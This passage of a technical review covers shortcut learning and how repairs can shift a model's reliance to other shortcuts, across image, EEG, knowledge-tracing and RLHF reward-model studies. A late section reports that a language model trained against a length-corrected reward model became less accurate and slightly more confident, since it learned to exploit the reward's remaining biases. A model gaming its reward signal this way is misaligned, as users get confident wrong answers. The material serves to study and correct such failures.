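| Objective | Added loss | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $\text{cross-entropy}(f(x_{\text{object}}), y)$ | Classify the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | $\text{KL}(f(x_{\text{no object}}), \text{uniform})$ | Make no confident prediction without the object |
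| Invariance | $\lVert \xi \odot (1-E)\rVert_1$ | Keep attribution off everything but the object |
| Alignment | $1-\cos(\xi, E)$ | Match the attribution map to the object's mask |

The sufficiency and uncertainty terms change the images that the model trains on, while the invariance and alignment terms constrain its attributions. On test images where the shortcut was random, training on altered images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, mainly because of the sufficiency term. Constraining the attributions raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, even though it increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. The researchers chose the strength of each term by its accuracy on the same test images, so even the 1.6-point gain may be optimistic.

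Sufficiency worked best for the patch and for strongly correlated backgrounds, because showing only the object removes both. It helped less with the color cast, which remains on the object. The results for the transformer were similar overall, with less room for improvement.

The improvement in explanations was also partly specific to the method used in training. It was clearest for gradient-based explanations and weaker for methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. A model would produce this pattern if its response to the shortcut had leveled off, like the one that ignores small changes in a tag's brightness.

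Attribution penalties can still help, but how much depends heavily on the data and the form of the penalty. On the digits that Ghitu and colleagues used, a plain gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2%.

The faithfulness of an explanation also doesn't show whether a repair worked, because a heat map that marks the shortcut can be perfectly faithful before the repair. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering pixels in the order that each explanation ranked them and noting when the prediction changed. For backgrounds with a 95% match, sufficiency improved accuracy and made the model rely more on the object, but all six kinds of explanation became less faithful.

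A more direct check is to test the model on images that contain only the object and on images that contain only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = \text{accuracy}_{\text{object only}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A good repair should raise both $\Phi$ and accuracy on a shifted test. $\Phi$ should rise because the first accuracy improves, or because the second falls without hurting the first, so it makes sense to check both accuracies.

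### Choosing a method

Deleting the shortcut and retraining is the best first choice when the shortcut is a separate column, event or region and the remaining input is enough for the task. An antibiotic order in a sepsis model is a clear example. For images, training only on the marked objects is a form of deletion, and this is probably a better use of the masks than an attribution penalty.

Projection suits a finished model when the shortcut has a clear direction and there is little time or data for retraining. The developer should compare accuracy on examples without the shortcut before and after projection. A fall like the one from 93.7% to 56.6% means the direction also carries the core signal, so the later layers need retraining.

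When the shortcut and the core signal are entangled, the choice of method depends on how many exceptions to the shortcut there are. With a hundred or more in each rare group, last-layer retraining on held-out examples is worth trying first because it is quick. If it fails, the core signal may not be reaching the last layer, and group DRO can change the earlier layers too. With only a handful of exceptions, counterfactual images are the most promising option if an expert can check them. The direction penalty is an alternative for a shortcut like a color cast, but it needs reliable labels and a validation set large enough to choose its settings.

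Any new examples of a rare group should go to validation first. If a model's true accuracy on the group is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 28 points with two validation images and 4 points with 100.

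## What the model relies on after removal

A model can keep most of its score after losing its main shortcut, as Watson and colleagues' tribunal classifier did. The remaining score may come from a subtler core signal or from another shortcut. In other cases, almost nothing remains. Membership inference attacks fell to near chance once researchers matched the member and non-member texts, and the Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.47 before doctors had placed any orders.

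The usual evaluations do not distinguish a model that now relies on a subtler signal from one that relies on a substitute shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues point out that these evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcut. Removing that shortcut can lead the model to rely on another that nobody has noticed.

### Checking the new model

The first step is to repeat the explanation on the new model, because the old heat maps or rankings describe the previous one. Even two models trained on the same data can differ. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared two networks trained on the same chest X-rays. The maps suggested a shortcut spread over the whole image for one network and a more local shortcut near the left corner for the other.

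A shifted test shows whether the predictions still depend on the old shortcut. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) describes one for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which look different depending on the reference electrode. One classifier trained on data in which the choice of reference electrode was correlated with the label "abnormal", and a control trained on data in which it was not. The table gives both classifiers' AUROCs on the same recordings.

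| Reference in the test data | Classifier exposed to the shortcut | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Goes with the label, as in training | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| Unrelated to the label | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| Reversed | 0.599 | 0.768 |

A repaired model's score should stay level, like the control's. But the score would also stay level if the model had switched to, say, the patient's age, because this test does not vary age. So someone who knows the field has to look at the newly important features, and the model needs a test on fresh data from another hospital or year, where accidental markers are less likely to be the same.

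A model can still encode a shortcut after its behavior improves. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined methods meant to make a model unlearn a shortcut. Some of them reduced the mistakes the shortcut caused, yet probes could detect it in the network's features about as well as before. This may be harmless while the last layer doesn't use it, but retraining that layer could bring the shortcut back.

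### A weak signal behind four shortcuts

A score near chance can also mislead, because the model may have failed to learn a signal that is present. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) built such a case from small photographs of cats and dogs. Each training image had four added markers: a patch in the corner, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each marker matched the label 95% of the time.

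A network trained on these images scored 99.2% on ordinary test images but 0.0% on its worst group. Alavi then edited the training images so that all four markers were random and trained a new network. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Retraining only the last layer of the original network raised its worst-group accuracy to just 19.0%. The bird networks had learned to recognize birds as well as backgrounds, but the original network here had apparently learned little about the animals.

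The confirmation is convincing because Alavi made the images and could test every combination of markers. Researchers can rarely do this with real data, and they seem to have published few cases of removing a dominant feature, finding a subtler signal and then confirming it independently.

### How the explanation changes

The nearest case on real data comes from knowledge tracing. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) fitted gradient-boosted trees to 13 features of students' behavior on the ASSISTments platform, then ranked the features by Shapley value.

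The 2009 data used by Padi and colleagues contained the leak described earlier, in which duplicate rows can put a copy of the current answer among the student's "earlier" ones. On the duplicate rows, accuracy over the last ten answers predicted the current answer with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.674 on first copies. When they removed the duplicates and recomputed everything, the model's AUROC fell and the feature ranking changed. No single feature then had an AUROC above 0.697, and four were between 0.674 and 0.697.

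After removal, the evidence was spread over several weaker features, many of them correlated. The feature rankings still hardly changed across random seeds and parts of the data, with rank correlations of 0.989 or higher. This stability is surprising because, in a linear model, a correlation of $r$ between two features multiplies the variance of each weight by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 3.4 for the most closely related pair in these data ($r = 0.84$). The dataset's 241,212 answers probably helped, and researchers studying a few hundred patients should not expect the same stability.

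Padi and colleagues also left out the time a student took on the current answer, since it isn't known until the student answers. The AUROC fell only from 0.786 to 0.775 on the 2009 data and from 0.777 to 0.771 on the 2012 data, so most of the score evidently came from earlier behavior. The second result replicates the first, but both datasets come from the same platform, so data from another platform would be a better, more independent test.

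Another leak in the same project made the model's explanation misleading before it was repaired. For each answer, the researchers had computed the skill's difficulty from all the other answers on that skill. Suppose students got 7 of 10 answers right. For a right answer, the other nine include 6 right ones (0.67), and for a wrong answer they include 7 (0.78). The feature therefore reveals the label in training, and the trees memorized the pattern. Skill difficulty rose to 36% of the total attribution, while the AUROC on test data dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. Padi and colleagues noticed the problem when removing the top-ranked features and retraining did not cause the damage they expected.

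### When another shortcut takes over

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a dataset contains two shortcuts and a developer deals with only one. They made pictures of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car had an urban or rural background and an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

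They then applied group DRO, which trains a model to do better on the group where it performs worst, using labels for one shortcut or for both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when a shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
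| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. A developer who tested only the labeled shortcut would have missed this increase and judged the correction a clear success.

Methods that guess the shortcut from a model's early mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, the ordinary model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 71%. The shortcut such a method corrected therefore depended on when it made its guess.

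Li and colleagues also found a real shortcut of this kind in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they made the model less dependent on texture, the watermark's effect on the carton class grew from 30 to 36 percentage points. This increase is much weaker evidence than the car picture results, because the class has only 50 test images, so 6 points is a difference of three images.

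Alavi offers a simple explanation for the pattern. In a linear model whose features are independent within each class, every feature adds its log odds to the score or subtracts them. For an image whose core signal is intact, the margin is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is a feature's predictivity and the sums cover only the shortcuts that nobody has removed. The model is right when $M$ is positive. With a core signal of 90% and two shortcuts of 95%, the margins are:

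| Image | Nothing removed | Object removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Removing the object makes the model wrong on images it used to get right, even though its weight on the background has not changed. This happens because the object's influence on the prediction had outweighed the background's. A larger loss on one group therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more heavily on the remaining shortcut. Its reliance can also increase, when two shortcuts carry overlapping information and a refitted model shifts weight to the one that is left.

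The worst case in the table never gets worse, so worst-group accuracy alone can hide the problem. Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

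### Length bias in reward models

A language model in training learns to write answers that its reward model scores highly. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, and developers have tried many ways to correct this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting for length can move the bias to another feature, such as how confident an answer sounds. Short answers leave less room for hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

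They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
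| Open-ended accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for right answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. But with the larger penalty, the model was wrong much more often on open-ended trivia questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty caused both.

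It is less clear how the damage happened. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by only 4, so most of the growing gap between them comes from wrong answers. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for open-ended accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. A penalty that was too strong might have produced some of the same results. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, did not change significantly.

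### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training produces new answers, whose features depend on the language model that training starts from.

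If training maximizes the reward $R$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. In a simple version of their argument, answers have three features that follow bell curves with a variance of 1: length, confidence and quality. The reward is $a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{confidence} + w \cdot \text{quality}$, and only the quality term is real. Deleting the length term changes the average answer as follows:

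$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{change in true reward} = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and $\sigma$ is the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With $a$, $w$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1, four starting models give four different outcomes:

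| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Confidence | True reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | no change | +0.3 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Quality improves, but confidence is inflated |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | The bias has moved and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.3 | no change | −0.3 | The correction removed something useful |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are identical. The weight $b$ does not appear in the result. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been lowering it, much as the object in the car pictures had outweighed the background.

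The proof shows that fixed tests can fail completely, but they can still be informative. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the accuracy of ten reward models on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well they worked in use. To tell the four outcomes apart, a developer has to train the language model with and without the correction, then measure both the quality and the other features of its answers.

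Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whether that had favored longer or shorter answers. The within-prompt result is the relevant one because training and answer selection compare answers to the same prompt.

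They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from their own retests. Twelve reported better answers after training but did not track enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward after training. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to show that a bias was gone rather than moved.

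One response is to use a method that doesn't require naming the bias in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into two parts and lets the reward depend on only one. The other part is meant to absorb features such as length, and training discourages it from carrying information about the reward. This could filter out biases that nobody listed. But the specific biases the paper analyzes are length and sycophancy, so a shift to another feature could still go unnoticed.

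### Overcorrection

Length is sometimes a sign of quality. A complete proof is longer than the same proof with a step missing, so a reward model that ignores length altogether may lose useful information.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a training pair less weight only when the reward model's preference depends heavily on surface features such as length and formatting. To measure this, they rewrite the preferred answer to neutralize those features and see how much the preference changes. When they computed the weights once, before training, accuracy on a reward-model benchmark was 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% without any correction. Updating the weights throughout training raised it to 73.1%. The early weights probably suppressed good examples, because it is hard to predict from an untrained reward model which shortcuts the trained one will use. All three figures come from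 a fixed test set, so they do not show how a language model trained on these rewards would behave.

A correction can also penalize the right answer in a particular kind of case. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that favors answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, since padding and flattery contain little information about the question. A safe refusal of a dangerous request also contains little information about the question, so it looks off-topic. The method switches the correction off when it disagrees too strongly with the human preference.

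To find out why a correction lowered quality, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction $c$ of it and varying $c$ between 0 and 1. Suppose quality falls with the square of an answer's distance from the ideal length. Uncorrected answers are 100 tokens too long, and fully corrected ones are 150 tokens too short. The distance is then $100 - 250c$, so the full correction overshoots and lowers quality, but any fraction between 0 and 0.8 improves it, and 0.4 is ideal. If no fraction improves on the uncorrected model, the correction has removed real information.

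### When to stop, and what to report

The search for shortcuts can reasonably stop once editing any remaining suspected shortcut changes the model's score no more than an irrelevant edit does, and the features behind the remaining score have passed an expert's review and a test on fresh data. If a new model trained without the shortcuts does no better than guessing, and neither a larger sample nor another type of model helps, the data probably contain no usable signal.

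Measuring the change in the score is important, not just counting changed predictions. When Alavi added eight redundant shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures, randomizing one of them rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on the score found all eight.

The irrelevant edit should be the same kind as the real one, such as swapping one forest for another when the background is the suspected shortcut. Alavi's test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits when the comparison edits were simpler, and none when they were matched.

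Someone also has to inspect a sample of the edits. Only 14% to 43% of the automatically generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the background, and an edit that leaves the shortcut in place can make a model appear to have stopped relying on it. Edits that damage the core signal are worse. On the bird photographs, Alavi got a worst-group accuracy of 93.4% by randomizing only the background. Also swapping the bird in 5% of the training images, without changing the label, cut that to 63.4%.

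In Alavi's linear model, a developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the core signal outweighs all the remaining ones combined. A 90% core signal (log-odds 2.20) outweighs one remaining 80% shortcut (1.39) but not two (2.77). No stopping rule covers a shortcut missing from the list of suspects, because the same training data can fit different accounts of which feature will hold up in use. A developer can therefore claim only that none of the tested features has taken over.

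A report on a removal should include:

- the scores before and after each removal, on ordinary and shifted tests, for every combination of label and shortcut
- the feature rankings before and after, with their variation across training runs and with correlated features grouped
- the list of suspects, and the share of inspected edits that failed or damaged the core signal
- where the fresh data came from and who reviewed the newly important features
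- for a reward model, the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers after training with and without the correction, for at least two starting models
- for a reward model, the spread of its scores before and after, because halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$
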